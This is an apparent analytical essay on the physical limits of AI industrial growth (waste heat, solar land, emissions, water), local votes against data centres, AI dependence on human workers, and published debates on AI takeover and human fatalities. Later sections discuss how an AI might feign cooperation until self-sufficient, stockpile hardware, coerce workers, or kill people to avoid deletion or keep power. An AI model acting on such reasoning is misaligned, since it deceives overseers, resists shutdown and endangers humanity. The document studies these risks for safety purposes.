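| 42 °C | 72% | 20 to 21 | roughly 10 to 20% | 18 to 19 |

The feedback figures for 6 and 12 °C assume that each extra watt warms the planet by the same amount, which becomes less certain as temperatures rise. The figure for 42 °C reflects the range in which detailed climate models tend to stop producing a stable, ocean-covered Earth.

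Most of the danger comes in the last few doublings. With feedbacks, an industry large enough to warm the Earth by 2 °C would need fewer than three more doublings to warm it by 12 °C. Those doublings would take about 13 years at the projected pace, or less than three if the industry doubled every year. The warming would also lag behind the industry's growth, because the ocean's upper layer takes years to warm and its depths take centuries. A fast-growing industry could therefore build enough power plants to make the Earth unlivable before most of the warming could be measured.

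An AI that grew enough to boil the oceans, as the fictional Sable does in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, would make most of the planet too hot for people long before then. By the simple formula, the two points are about three doublings apart.

### Why a large mistake moves the date only a little

Scientists worried about waste heat long before AI used much power. In 1969 the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko calculated that if human energy use kept growing at the rates of the time, the heat from it would rival the energy from the Sun in under 200 years.

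In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), Murphy did a similar calculation for energy use that grows by 2.3 percent a year, or tenfold each century. At that rate, the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. Murphy presents this as an absurd result, to show that such growth has to stop, and thinks energy use will more plausibly peak within decades.

Balbi and Lingam find that if energy use grew by about 1 percent a year, an Earth-like planet would become uninhabitable within 1,000 years of when the growth began. The date doesn't depend much on the starting figures, because growth is exponential. A tenfold error in the initial energy use, or in the share of it that becomes heat, shifts the date by only 3.3 doublings, or 16 years for data centres growing at the projected pace.

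The growth rate matters much more. At Murphy's 2.3 percent a year, energy use doubles every 30 years, while the projection for data centres is nearly 16 percent a year. But Murphy starts from all human energy use, which has grown at a similar rate for a century, whereas the data centre projection covers only five years. Extending it for 70 years requires a large assumption, that the industry will keep up its early pace after it has become thousands of times larger.

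Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, expect heat to become the main limit on AI within decades if computing keeps growing exponentially, but they give no calculation to support that timing. They also suggest that AI could offset its own heat by making the rest of the economy more efficient, for example by finding better routes for cargo ships. But even eliminating all present human energy use would save only 20 TW, less than 2 percent of the 1,220 TW at the marker.

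### Solar power takes land

Fossil fuels and nuclear reactors release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the ground. A solar panel collects energy that was already arriving, most of which would have become heat anyway. Panels add heat mainly because they are usually darker than the ground they cover and reflect less sunlight back to space.

Solar panels add some heat to the Earth by absorbing sunlight that the ground would have reflected, so Zhu and Zhu are slightly too generous in calling solar power "thermodynamically safe". Balbi and Lingam calculate that an ideal panel that reflected nothing, on a planet that reflects 30 percent of its sunlight, would add 0.3 units of heat for each unit of power. Real panels turn about a fifth of sunlight into electricity and reflect about a tenth, while crops reflect about a fifth. Panels on farmland therefore absorb an extra tenth of the sunlight,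 which adds half a unit of heat for each unit of electricity, compared with three for a nuclear plant. Over pale desert sand, the extra heat can exceed the electricity produced.

Land is a tighter limit. A good yield for a solar farm today is 1,000 megawatt-hours per hectare each year. At that yield, powering every data centre in 2025 would have taken about 485,000 hectares, an area equal to 0.03 percent of the world's cropland. Five doublings of data centres' electricity use would raise that share to 1 percent, and between eight and nine would raise it to 10 percent. After nearly twelve, the solar farms would cover as much land as all the world's crops.

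The solar panels need not stand on cropland. The Sahara alone has room for almost eleven doublings, though cables, dust and national borders would make it hard to use all of it. Worldwide pressure on farmland would probably begin between the eighth and twelfth doubling, in about 40 to 55 years at the projected pace or 8 to 12 years with yearly doublings. In some places, solar developers could start outbidding farmers for land much earlier.

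Solar farms with today's yields would have to cover nearly three-quarters of all land, including Antarctica, to supply 1,220 TW, which is 1 percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs. An AI industry that relied on them would destroy farming before it used that much electricity. Panels twice as productive would delay this by only one doubling of the industry's electricity use.

For now, solar power is growing faster than data centres can use it. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that solar output will rise by over 600 TWh a year, more than all the electricity data centres used in 2025. Other users will take much of that power, and many data centres will still run on gas.

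### Fumes, water and oxygen

An AI industry that burned fossil fuels would damage the climate much sooner through carbon dioxide than through direct heat. Within about two months, the carbon dioxide from burning gas has trapped more heat than the burning released, and it goes on trapping heat for centuries. If data centres grew to 20 TW, about as much as all present human energy use, and ran entirely on gas, they would emit around 70 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, nearly twice what the world now emits from fossil fuels. Reaching 20 TW would take between eight and nine doublings, about six fewer than reaching the 1 percent marker for heat.

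Current emissions are much smaller. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports the IEA's forecast for the rest of the decade. In its April 2026 report, the IEA projected that data centres would emit about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or 2 percent of emissions from electricity generation worldwide. Other pollutants, such as soot from generators and chemicals from chip factories, do most of their harm nearby.

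Water is also mostly a local problem. Even if every data centre had used 4.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, Microsoft's upper limit for sites on land, they would have used about 2.3 cubic kilometres in total in 2025. People take around 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water a year from rivers, lakes and wells, mostly for farming. After ten doublings of electricity use, data centres using water at the same rate would need about as much as irrigation does. But operators could switch to closed loops or seawater well before that, as some already do where water is scarce.

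Oxygen is the least urgent concern. Burning all known reserves of coal, oil and gas would use up well under 1 percent of the oxygen in the air. If photosynthesis stopped, people would run out of food thousands of years before they ran out of oxygen. Machines could suffocate people only through a huge and probably deliberate effort to remove oxygen, or over a very long time.

### Could it happen by accident?

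In the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises on security, describes his work with two colleagues on whether AI could kill every human. They concluded that ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, even if AI sped it up, because some people could survive near the poles.

Releasing certain industrial gases would take far fewer resources than making the Earth unlivable with waste heat. These gases trap heat much more strongly than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the plastic people make each year, would leave nowhere on Earth cool enough for people. An AI would have to intend extinction, control the chemical plants, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep going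 after society had collapsed. Vermeer concludes that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident.

Waste heat is a partial exception, because an industry that kept growing could make the Earth too hot for people even if nobody intended to kill anyone. Producing waste heat equal to 6 percent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs would take about 2.5 million large nuclear plants, and the world now has around 440 reactors. People would notice growth on that scale, so they would either have agreed to it or already have lost the power to stop it.

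Vermeer also uses human extinction as the test, which is stricter than the loss of human habitat. If a few thousand people survived on a warm Arctic coast, humanity would not be extinct, but nearly everyone would have died.

### How quickly could machines multiply?

The estimate of one doubling a year comes from studies of an economy in which AI and robots do all the work. Today, a country can build more factories but cannot quickly add workers to run them. If machines could do every job, factories could produce both the workers and more factories, and growth would depend on how fast the whole system could copy itself.

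*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) bases one of its two estimates of how fast industry could grow on US manufacturing. US manufacturers produce about half as much value in a year as their buildings and equipment are worth, so factories that made only more factories would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut the doubling time to a year or less.

The second estimate is based on a hypothetical humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year, partly because it works around the clock. It would pay for itself in five months. Adding the cost of new factories lengthens the doubling time to between one and two years, and savings on human labour shorten it to about one year.

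Davidson and Hadshar then expect growth to accelerate, because manufacturers learn to build robots more cheaply as they produce more of them. If the number of robots doubled every year at first, and the doubling time halved after every three doublings, the 14 or 15 doublings to the 1 percent marker would take about six years. They think robots might eventually double in days or weeks, because fruit flies and rats can. But those animals grow from food, so they are only a loose guide to how fast an industry could build mines and chip factories.

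Davidson and Hadshar also calculate how many robots the Earth could hold if 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the planet powered them. That is about 10,000 TW, and today's solar farms would have to cover more than the Earth's entire surface, oceans included, to produce it. The real ceiling is probably much lower, at least until panels improve. They describe their work as a rough note, and elsewhere in it they put the first doublings at "a few years".

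Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses more detailed data from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it owns. Binder calculates that a fully automated economy with the production methods of 2017 could double its output about every year, or closer to every two years if it ran on solar panels, batteries and nuclear power. If it put only half its output into growth, it would double every 20 months.

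Growth would be slower at first, because the robots and automated factories don't exist yet. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and then two years to double again. Generation would have to double between eight and nine times from today's world total to reach 1,220 TW. If the later doublings took one to two years each, it would reach that level about 13 to 19 years after AI could do all human work.

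We can't tell from these calculations whether anyone would let such growth continue. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder had shown such an explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was. Binder accepts that people might prevent one, but argues that this would be hard because any country that held back would risk falling far behind another that went ahead.

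### What could slow the doublings

Production of real robots is growing more slowly than these models suggest. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that output across all types doubles about every three years. Production of humanoid robots has been doubling every six months, but only about 16,000 were made in 2025. Current supplies of one precision gear component would limit humanoid production to around 500,000 a year. At the recent pace, manufacturers would reach that limit in about two and a half years unless suppliers expanded.

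Data centres face similar shortages. The IEA describes long waits for grid connections, a rush to buy gas turbines, and a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need. It expects the memory shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. The IEA thinks these bottlenecks make very rapid growth before 2030 less likely, but that growth could be faster afterwards if investment removes them.

Greater efficiency has slowed the growth of AI's energy use without stopping it. The IEA finds that the energy used for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. Yet the electricity use of data centres grew by 17 percent in 2025, and that of AI-focused ones by 50 percent, because more people used AI and gave it harder work. A task for an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply. Efficiency could even encourage growth by making AI cheaper.

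Efficiency also has physical limits. Murphy notes that electric motors already turn 80 to 90 percent of their energy into motion. Computing has far more room to improve, but an automated economy would also smelt metal and move earth, and better chips would do little to reduce the energy this takes.

Demand might be the strongest limit on growth. The IEA estimates that economic growth driven by AI would raise the world's energy use by only 1 to 4 percent by 2035, partly because it expects most of that growth in services that need little energy. The estimate assumes that AI raises productivity in an otherwise familiar economy, so it doesn't rule out Binder's scenario, in which machines replace all workers.

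But even in Binder's scenario, meeting people's own needs would not overheat the planet. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If energy use also rose tenfold, to about 200 TW, its direct heat would warm the Earth by about 0.3 °C. Another five doublings or so would make large regions unlivable. Some of that further growth might go to luxuries nobody has thought of yet, but most would probably have to serve something other than human comfort, such as an arms race between countries or the aims of the AIs themselves.

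## Who supplies AI's needs today, and how long will AIs depend on people?

People supply everything AI systems need today. They own the chips, run the power plants, replace broken parts and decide whether a new data centre can go ahead. If everyone died tomorrow, most AI systems would probably stop within days. Forecasts of when AIs could manage without people range from a few years to never.

### Who owns, powers and repairs the machines

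Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It puts the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5 percent. These estimates miss some owners.

Several leading AI developers rent nearly all their compute. OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, while Anthropic relies mainly on Google and Amazon. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-funded developers together were probably using less than half. Much of the rest serves cloud customers or is used for older kinds of work, such as choosing which advertisements people see. Google, for example, divides its chips among its AI lab, the rest of the company and outside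 customers, according to Epoch AI.

No AI system legally owns a chip. Companies buy chips because they expect people to pay for the results, so growth in compute would slow if customers and investors lost interest. A few companies own most of the compute, so governments would have few owners to deal with if they wanted to switch it off. But an AI that gained influence over those companies could also reach most of the world's compute.

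The machines also need constant attention. In 2024 Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. Over 54 days, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times, about once every three hours. Software handled almost all the restarts, and engineers had to intervene in a major way only three times. But someone still has to replace chips that fail permanently. Chip problems caused more than half of the interruptions. If each of those had ruined a different chip, Meta would at that rate have lost about a tenth of its chips in a year and half of them in about seven years.

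### Why dependence might protect human habitat

As long as AI depends on a large workforce of miners, electricians and chip engineers, it also depends on the habitat those people need to live. An AI that poisoned the air or starved the workers would soon run short of parts. People also pay for every power plant and data centre, and can refuse the ones that harm them.

This is a good reply to the claim that machine needs already set AIs against human habitat. But it holds only if people can and will refuse, and only while AIs need them. Disputes over data centres provide some evidence on whether people will refuse.

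### Forty-one votes

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They sided against the industry in 40 of them, Greenwood (2026) reports in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*. Five measures were complete bans, twelve were partial bans and three were six-month pauses. Others changed zoning rules or required a public vote on projects that would use more than a set amount of land, electricity or water.

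Ohio alone had 21 of the measures. Four of its towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). That limit is about a fortieth of the power the largest new AI campuses need. The margins were often wide. Overall, 77 percent of the vote went against data centres, according to Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

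The exception was Harwood, a small town in North Dakota, where residents voted 325 to 105 against stricter reviews for large projects. The town had already rezoned 320 acres of farmland for a data centre, which the measure would not have affected. Its mayor argued that the reviews would cost the town too much and would also apply to other businesses. So the vote is not clear evidence that residents wanted more data centres.

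The 41 places are not a fair sample of the country, because residents tend to organise a vote where they already object to something, and citizens started more than half of the measures. But opposition in Ohio goes well beyond the towns that voted. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

These results show that people can refuse a data centre near their homes, but they are much weaker evidence that people can limit the industry as a whole. A company that loses a vote in one town can build in another, and two of the Illinois measures only expressed opposition. To cap total compute, voters would need state or national laws, and probably agreements between countries.

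### Bills, water and air

Much of the anger is about electricity bills. PJM Interconnection runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois. It holds auctions that pay power plants in advance to be available when demand is highest, and households pay part of the cost. Data centres account for nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions, according to PJM's independent market monitor (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*).

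The share looks much smaller when the comparison includes all wholesale power costs, such as fuel and transmission. Howland's *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (2026) reports that those costs had risen by 46 percent to $56.7 billion for the year to date. Data centres' 9 percent share is about $5 billion, so by this measure they caused less than a third of the roughly $18 billion increase.

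In November, state consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone its next auction until it removed data centres from its demand forecast. They warned that consumers might otherwise pay billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

High bills make people poorer but don't make the place they live less habitable. The complaints about water, air and farmland bear more directly on the argument about habitat. Trapnell lists water use and large land footprints among voters' worries, along with noise and pressure on the grid. All of these harms are local so far.

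The clearest dispute about air concerns gas turbines that the AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, installed in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a data centre across the state line in Memphis. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026. It counted at least 27 turbines without permits and estimated that they could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. It wants pollution controls and fines of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

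Mississippi's environmental regulator had told xAI that the turbines were exempt because they sat on trailers and would each stay for less than a year. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that a federal judge rejected that reasoning on 30 October and let the case go ahead. According to the complaint, xAI had begun installing the turbines in August 2025, more than a year earlier. People could object to the pollution in court, but the process was slow.

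A plan to protect people from high electricity bills may worsen air pollution by encouraging data centres to burn gas. In August the grid operator PJM asked federal regulators to approve the plan, which covers new customers that use 50 megawatts or more. From June 2027, those that had not arranged their own power supply would be among the first to lose power when the grid ran short, such as in a heatwave. The plan is described in Chilsen's *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable* (2026), written for an Illinois consumer group that welcomes it. People running the grid would still be able to cut off those customers' power, but this gives companies a reason to build their own power plants, and gas turbines are among the quickest to install. A data centre with its own plant still depends on pipelines and repair crews, but less on the people who run the public grid.

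### Who stood on each side

Residents' groups led much of the opposition. Conserve Ohio, whose members come from both main parties, supported charter changes to restrict large data centres in ten towns and villages, and all ten adopted them, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). Mahoney traces much of the national movement to Black-led groups in Memphis that had fought xAI's pollution there. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for a pause in construction.

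Leading the Future, a political committee, backed the industry with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale. Its network spent millions of dollars on the elections, and Ruddock thinks it got little for the money. The US Justice Department also tried to end the NAACP's lawsuit in the Southaven case, but the court refused.

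Reynolds (2026), in *Some Nevada unions love data centers*, reports that some labour unions wanted more data centre projects and others wanted a moratorium. A data centre can give building workers years of employment, while a hotel worker nearby may notice only a higher power bill.

In all these disputes, people argued with other people about what machines need. The disputes are good evidence that people will resist harms much smaller than the loss of a habitable planet. They also suggest that AIs would not face a united humanity, because some people would expect to profit from the machines. But they don't show what would happen in an economy where companies no longer needed voters' work or money, as in industrial dehumanization.

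### What AIs would have to do for themselves

In January 2026 Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence", which people define in many ways. An AI clever enough to run a power station would not yet be self-sufficient if people had never given it the robots to do so. A few computers running off solar panels would not count either, because they could not build more of themselves.

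Much of the work they would need to take over is highly specialised:

| Stage | What it involves | What people do now |
|---|---|---|
| Quartz | Very pure quartz, mostly from one area of North Carolina, for the pots that hold molten silicon | Run the mines; after a hurricane closed them in 2024, crews had to restore power and clear roads |
| Wafers | Growing large silicon crystals and slicing them thinly | Five companies in Japan, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea make most of the supply |
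| Lithography | Printing patterns a few billionths of a metre wide | One Dutch company, ASML, sells the most advanced machines, each with about 100,000 parts |
| Chip factories | Often more than 1,000 steps, over about three months | Engineers adjust settings and trace the causes of defects |
| Power | Fuel, generators, cables and large transformers | Crews mend lines and run plants; a new transformer can take years to arrive |
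| Repair | Replacing chips, pumps, fans and the robots' own parts | Technicians find the fault and fit the replacement |

If people disappeared, power would fail first. Data centres usually keep enough diesel on site for one to several days, and most power grids would not last long without operators. Some isolated solar or hydroelectric plants might run for months or years. Microsoft's Natick servers worked untouched on the seabed for two years, but only because people on land kept the Orkney grid running.

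Even with reliable power, the AIs would slowly lose their hardware. AI Impacts says an AI chip works for about five to seven years. It adds that only a few organisations can carry out each step in making a replacement, and that their engineers learn much of what they know by working alongside experienced colleagues, not from manuals.

Timothy B. Lee makes the same point in his debate with Cotra by imagining that everyone in the chip industry vanished but left behind all the machines and textbooks. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from producing faulty chips.

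Cotra's definition requires more than replacing what wears out. The AIs could first multiply by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. To keep multiplying after that, they would need new mines, factories and power plants. They would also have to cope with heat and pollution from their own industry and protect themselves from rare disasters, such as a solar storm that burned out power grids. Cotra expects they would eventually need science well beyond what people know now, and might end up running on microscopic machines that copy themselves like bacteria.

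### Cotra's ten years and Lee's fifty

Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient within five years of January 2026, and more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10 percent, and his median estimate is 50 years. He sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

They disagree much less about AIs' intelligence than about robots' bodies. Lee would not be surprised if AIs had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but he thinks robots are nowhere near able to replace human workers, partly because human hands are hard to match. A human hand has many touch sensors and can hold an object firmly without crushing it. Gripping this way is much harder for robots than dancing, which looks more impressive.

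Cotra thinks the robots' "brains" are probably the main problem, as she believes they were for self-driving cars. If so, better AI could very quickly make existing robot bodies much more useful. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most jobs if people redesigned other machines to suit them, for example with bigger knobs.

Repairs worry Lee at least as much. A human body heals its own cuts and can work for decades, but a robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor is not worth buying, however skilful it is. Lee's example is Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver food. When he saw them at a university six years earlier, they worked well and he expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot, but most places still have no such robots. Lee suspects that repairs, human labour and thin profits held it back, rather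 than the lack of a technical breakthrough.

Some of the remaining work is also scattered across many places. Lee mentions people who climb telephone poles to replace cables or crawl under buildings to connect them. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the 1 percent of tasks its robots can't do, that person has to be in Chile. Lee therefore expects people and specialised robots to keep working together for a long time. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these odd jobs, much as general AI models learned to write essays and computer programs at about the same time.

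Cotra suggests two ways AIs could acquire tacit factory knowledge. Chip companies could train AIs on the work of their most skilled staff to help meet the huge demand for chips. A sufficiently intelligent AI could also learn an unfamiliar job as a person would, by reading, trying and making mistakes. This second way would require AIs to learn from much less experience than they do now. It would also require time to make mistakes, and there would be little of it if the power had already failed.

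Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots. The timing depends heavily on how fast production grows. If production of humanoid robots kept doubling every six months, from about 16,000 in 2025, manufacturers would have made 100 million in total by 2032. If it doubled every year, they would reach that total by 2037, and if it doubled every three years, as production of all types of robots does, by about 2056. These estimates don't account for robots wearing out, which is the problem Lee stresses.

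Fast growth could therefore produce enough robots for Cotra's forecast, if the robots were good enough. Lee's figure of less than 10 percent within 20 years would seem too low if production were the only limit, but it rests mostly on his doubts about robots' hands and durability. Evidence that a general-purpose robot can work in an ordinary factory for a year with few repairs would seriously weaken his case, but a large rise in sales of robots that mostly perform in demonstrations would not.

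Cotra splits the path into more stages in a later post for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines can just about keep it going without people. It reaches "parity" when losing the AIs would slow it more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when people only get in the way, as they now do in computer chess. No major industry has reached even adequacy. Farm machines are far better than they were in the Middle Ages, but they would stand idle and harvests would fail if nobody could do farm work.

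Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. She thinks the resulting AIs could learn physical trades quickly, so making and powering AI hardware would then go through the same stages. Her forecast is much shorter than Lee's because she expects very capable AIs to solve the robotics problems, while Lee extrapolates from how quickly people have made progress on them.

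### Killing everyone too early

Yudkowsky warned that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could mean everyone falling dead in the same second. AI Impacts responded that killing everyone would be a potential murder-suicide if the AI still depended on them.

AI Impacts argues that even a very intelligent AI could not be confident of working out how to run the supply chain until it had tried. Good robot hands would help, but most people have good hands and still could not run a chip factory without years of practice. The AI could test its skills in advance, but people could notice it practising chip-making much more easily than they could tell whether it was lying about its goals.

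A commenter complained that the argument leaves out ways to make these problems easier because it was written without a serious attempt to solve them from the AI's point of view. For example, an AI could stockpile chips and spare parts, then run only a few copies of itself while it learned to make more hardware. This might give it years or decades. It would still need a power supply it could maintain and robots that lasted long enough to build other robots.

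The argument also assumes an AI with long-term goals. AI Impacts accepts this, and adds that an AI without such goals would have less reason to kill everyone. A bigger gap is that the argument doesn't account for desperation. Suppose an AI expected people to delete it next week, and saw a 1 percent chance of preventing that peacefully and a 5 percent chance of surviving without people. Killing everyone might look like the better gamble, even though the AI would probably not survive. An AI could also overestimate its own abilities.

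So dependence on people gives a patient and well-informed AI a strong reason not to exterminate them early. It protects much less against reckless AIs, and against disasters that kill most people but leave the necessary workers alive.

### How many people would AIs need?

Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. Even if 50 million workers each needed three other people to feed and care for them and their families, the total would be 200 million people, less than 3 percent of humanity.

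The true number may be much higher, because it is hard to separate the AI industry from the rest of the economy. A chip factory needs chemicals, and the chemical plant needs valves, trucks and tyres, which all have their own suppliers. Collier, who hosted the debate, raised this difficulty. Still, almost any plausible number leaves out a great many people whose deaths would not stop chip production. An AI that only wanted to protect its supplies would have reason to keep the air clean around a chip factory, but little reason to protect the harvest in a country with no useful mines or factories.

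Needing people also gives an AI a reason to control them. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved workers and used violence to keep them working. Being needed gives people power only if they are free to stop working and enough of them agree to do so.

Lee can imagine an AI running a whole society through people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions exactly. He hopes people would not put up with this, but thinks it could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace these workers. An AI might not need force, since most people who mine quartz or mend power lines never learn which computers their work supports, and ordinary wages could be enough to keep them working. Cotra notes that AIs might take and keep control of the world while still relying on people for physical work.

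Coercion would become easier as the number of necessary workers fell. AI Impacts argues that an AI would find it hard to persuade or enslave everyone with the relevant skills, because they live in many countries and have different beliefs. This is a good argument if AI needs tens of millions of workers, but a weaker one if it needs only a few thousand. Cotra worries that at that stage a small group of coerced workers or willing helpers could be enough. Each remaining worker would be harder to replace, which would make a strike more powerful, but an AI would also have fewer people to watch.

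### Waiting while people build the robots

The number of people AIs depend on could fall without any AI plotting to reduce it. Companies already automate work to save money and increase production, and Cotra expects AI developers and chipmakers to race to do so. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years once AIs could do the work. The votes of November 2026 give some reason to expect longer delays for data centres and power plants. They matter less for a company replacing workers with robots in a factory it already owns, which rarely needs its neighbours' permission.

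This makes it harder to spot an AI that is preparing to do without people. Practising chip-making would look like ordinary work if the AI's owner had asked it to automate the factory, though AI Impacts may be right that it would be conspicuous otherwise. An AI with hostile aims could do its job well for years while people removed its dependence on them. Its good behaviour in that period would be weak evidence of what it would do afterwards, because hostile and friendly AIs would both have reasons to cooperate.

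Cotra also expects a confusing stage when robots do most of the work and nobody knows whether the few people still working are essential. She wants researchers to map the whole industry in advance, from mines to power plants, and to track how many people could die without affecting the AIs.

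## What would it cost AIs to leave the Earth habitable?

If AIs could make and repair all their own hardware, and no government or army could stop them, they could leave the Earth habitable by giving up almost nothing compared with everything they could eventually reach. Even writers who expect such AIs to kill everyone accept this. They disagree with their critics about whether the AIs would have any reason to make so small a sacrifice. An AI in a hurry would also have to give up much more.

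### Fuel, atoms and rivals

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares argues that an AI that didn't care about people at all would destroy them. One reason he gives is that living things contain energy, which the AI could use to think or build faster. The Sun offers far more, but Soares points out that the AI could harvest the biosphere too, as long as this yielded more energy than it used.

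Soares recalled, without rechecking, that burning a square metre of biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as a square metre of sunlight provides in a day. For land, this is about right. Living things hold roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, about 80 percent of it in plants, and burning them all would release about 2.2 × 10²² joules. Sunlight delivers that much energy to the land in about nine days. But an AI could burn the biosphere only once, and the Sun gives off that much energy in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. The fuel would matter more to an AI industry in its early stages, since it equals about 35 years of human energy use at the present rate.

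Soares also quotes Yudkowsky's remark that people are "made of atoms which it can use for something else". All living people together weigh about 400 million tonnes, less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass, so their bodies would add almost nothing to an AI's raw materials.

Sunlight is a more serious matter. An AI might surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), and Soares expects the Earth would then freeze. Collectors inside the Earth's orbit would warm it with some of their infrared waste heat, which might prevent freezing, but plants can't grow on infrared, so people would still lose their food.

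Soares's other reason is that people who had built one superintelligence might build another, which could threaten the first. He thinks killing people would be easier than watching them all forever. Another participant in the discussion replied that several superintelligent guards for each person would use little energy compared with the person's own body, and that the guards could also look after people's habitat.

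Soares thinks people still keep cows because nobody can yet turn their matter into something more useful. Horses became much rarer once cars arrived, and many of the remaining ones are alive because some people like them. An AI that enjoyed having people around would spare us too. But Soares thinks that making an AI care about us even slightly, and keep caring as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as solving alignment as a whole.

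### Christiano's month

Christiano replied that Soares should have used numbers. He guesses that killing people would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. He considers the biosphere's energy negligible and thinks sparing people would mainly delay the AI. An AI that built industry as fast as possible would wreck human habitat as a side effect, which Christiano finds much more plausible than a Dyson sphere killing people. He guesses that keeping the planet livable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year.

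A month costs so little because the AI could use the resources of other galaxies for billions of years. What it loses by waiting is the most distant part of the universe. Space is expanding, and a spacecraft that left today at almost the speed of light could reach only galaxies that are now within about 16.5 billion light-years. That distance shrinks by about one light-year each year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share of the reachable universe lost in a year is

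3 × 1 / 16,500,000,000, or about 1 in 5.5 billion

A month's delay therefore loses about 1 part in 66 billion, which falls within Christiano's range.

When the sacrifice is that small, Christiano argues, even a tiny preference would decide the matter. A trillionth of humanity's yearly resources is about $100, and people willingly spend far more than that on preserving nature, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. An AI might care slightly about the civilisation that created it, but it might also have a slight preference for harming it, which would matter just as much. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50 percent, and thought Soares had failed to explain why it wasn't 1 percent.

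Christiano thinks most of that risk comes from cases that involve more than an indifferent AI collecting resources. AIs at war with one another might need to grow quickly or seize what people have. A fairly weak AI might kill many people to win control or carry out a threat. An AI might also want something specific that leaves no room for people, such as turning the Earth into one giant data centre.

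Soares answered that he hadn't thought much about these questions. He doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks one AI would quickly gain a decisive lead. He finds it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but expects that it would build an improved imitation of them instead of keeping the originals. He compares this to people who set out to preserve nature and then redesign it so wild animals no longer suffer. He also insisted that his essay dealt only with an utterly indifferent AI. Christiano accepts that such an AI could kill everyone for resources, but thinks this is a less likely cause of extinction than the others.

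### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he puts probabilities on each part of the argument. He assumes that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power, then reasons roughly as follows:

1. Keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. That would cost well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually use.
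2. There is about an 85 percent chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to pay this, either because they care a little or because someone else would reward them.
3. There is about a 20 percent chance that a slight motive isn't enough. The AIs might have a much stronger motive, which lowers this to about 15 percent.
4. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.85 gives a 72 percent chance that industry spares most people. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly at all, so Greenblatt raises this to about 75 percent.
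5. That leaves a 25 percent chance that industry kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.
6. AIs that actively want to kill people, or to change them beyond recognition, add about 4 percentage points to the chance of extinction. Killing people in order to take or keep power adds about as much again.

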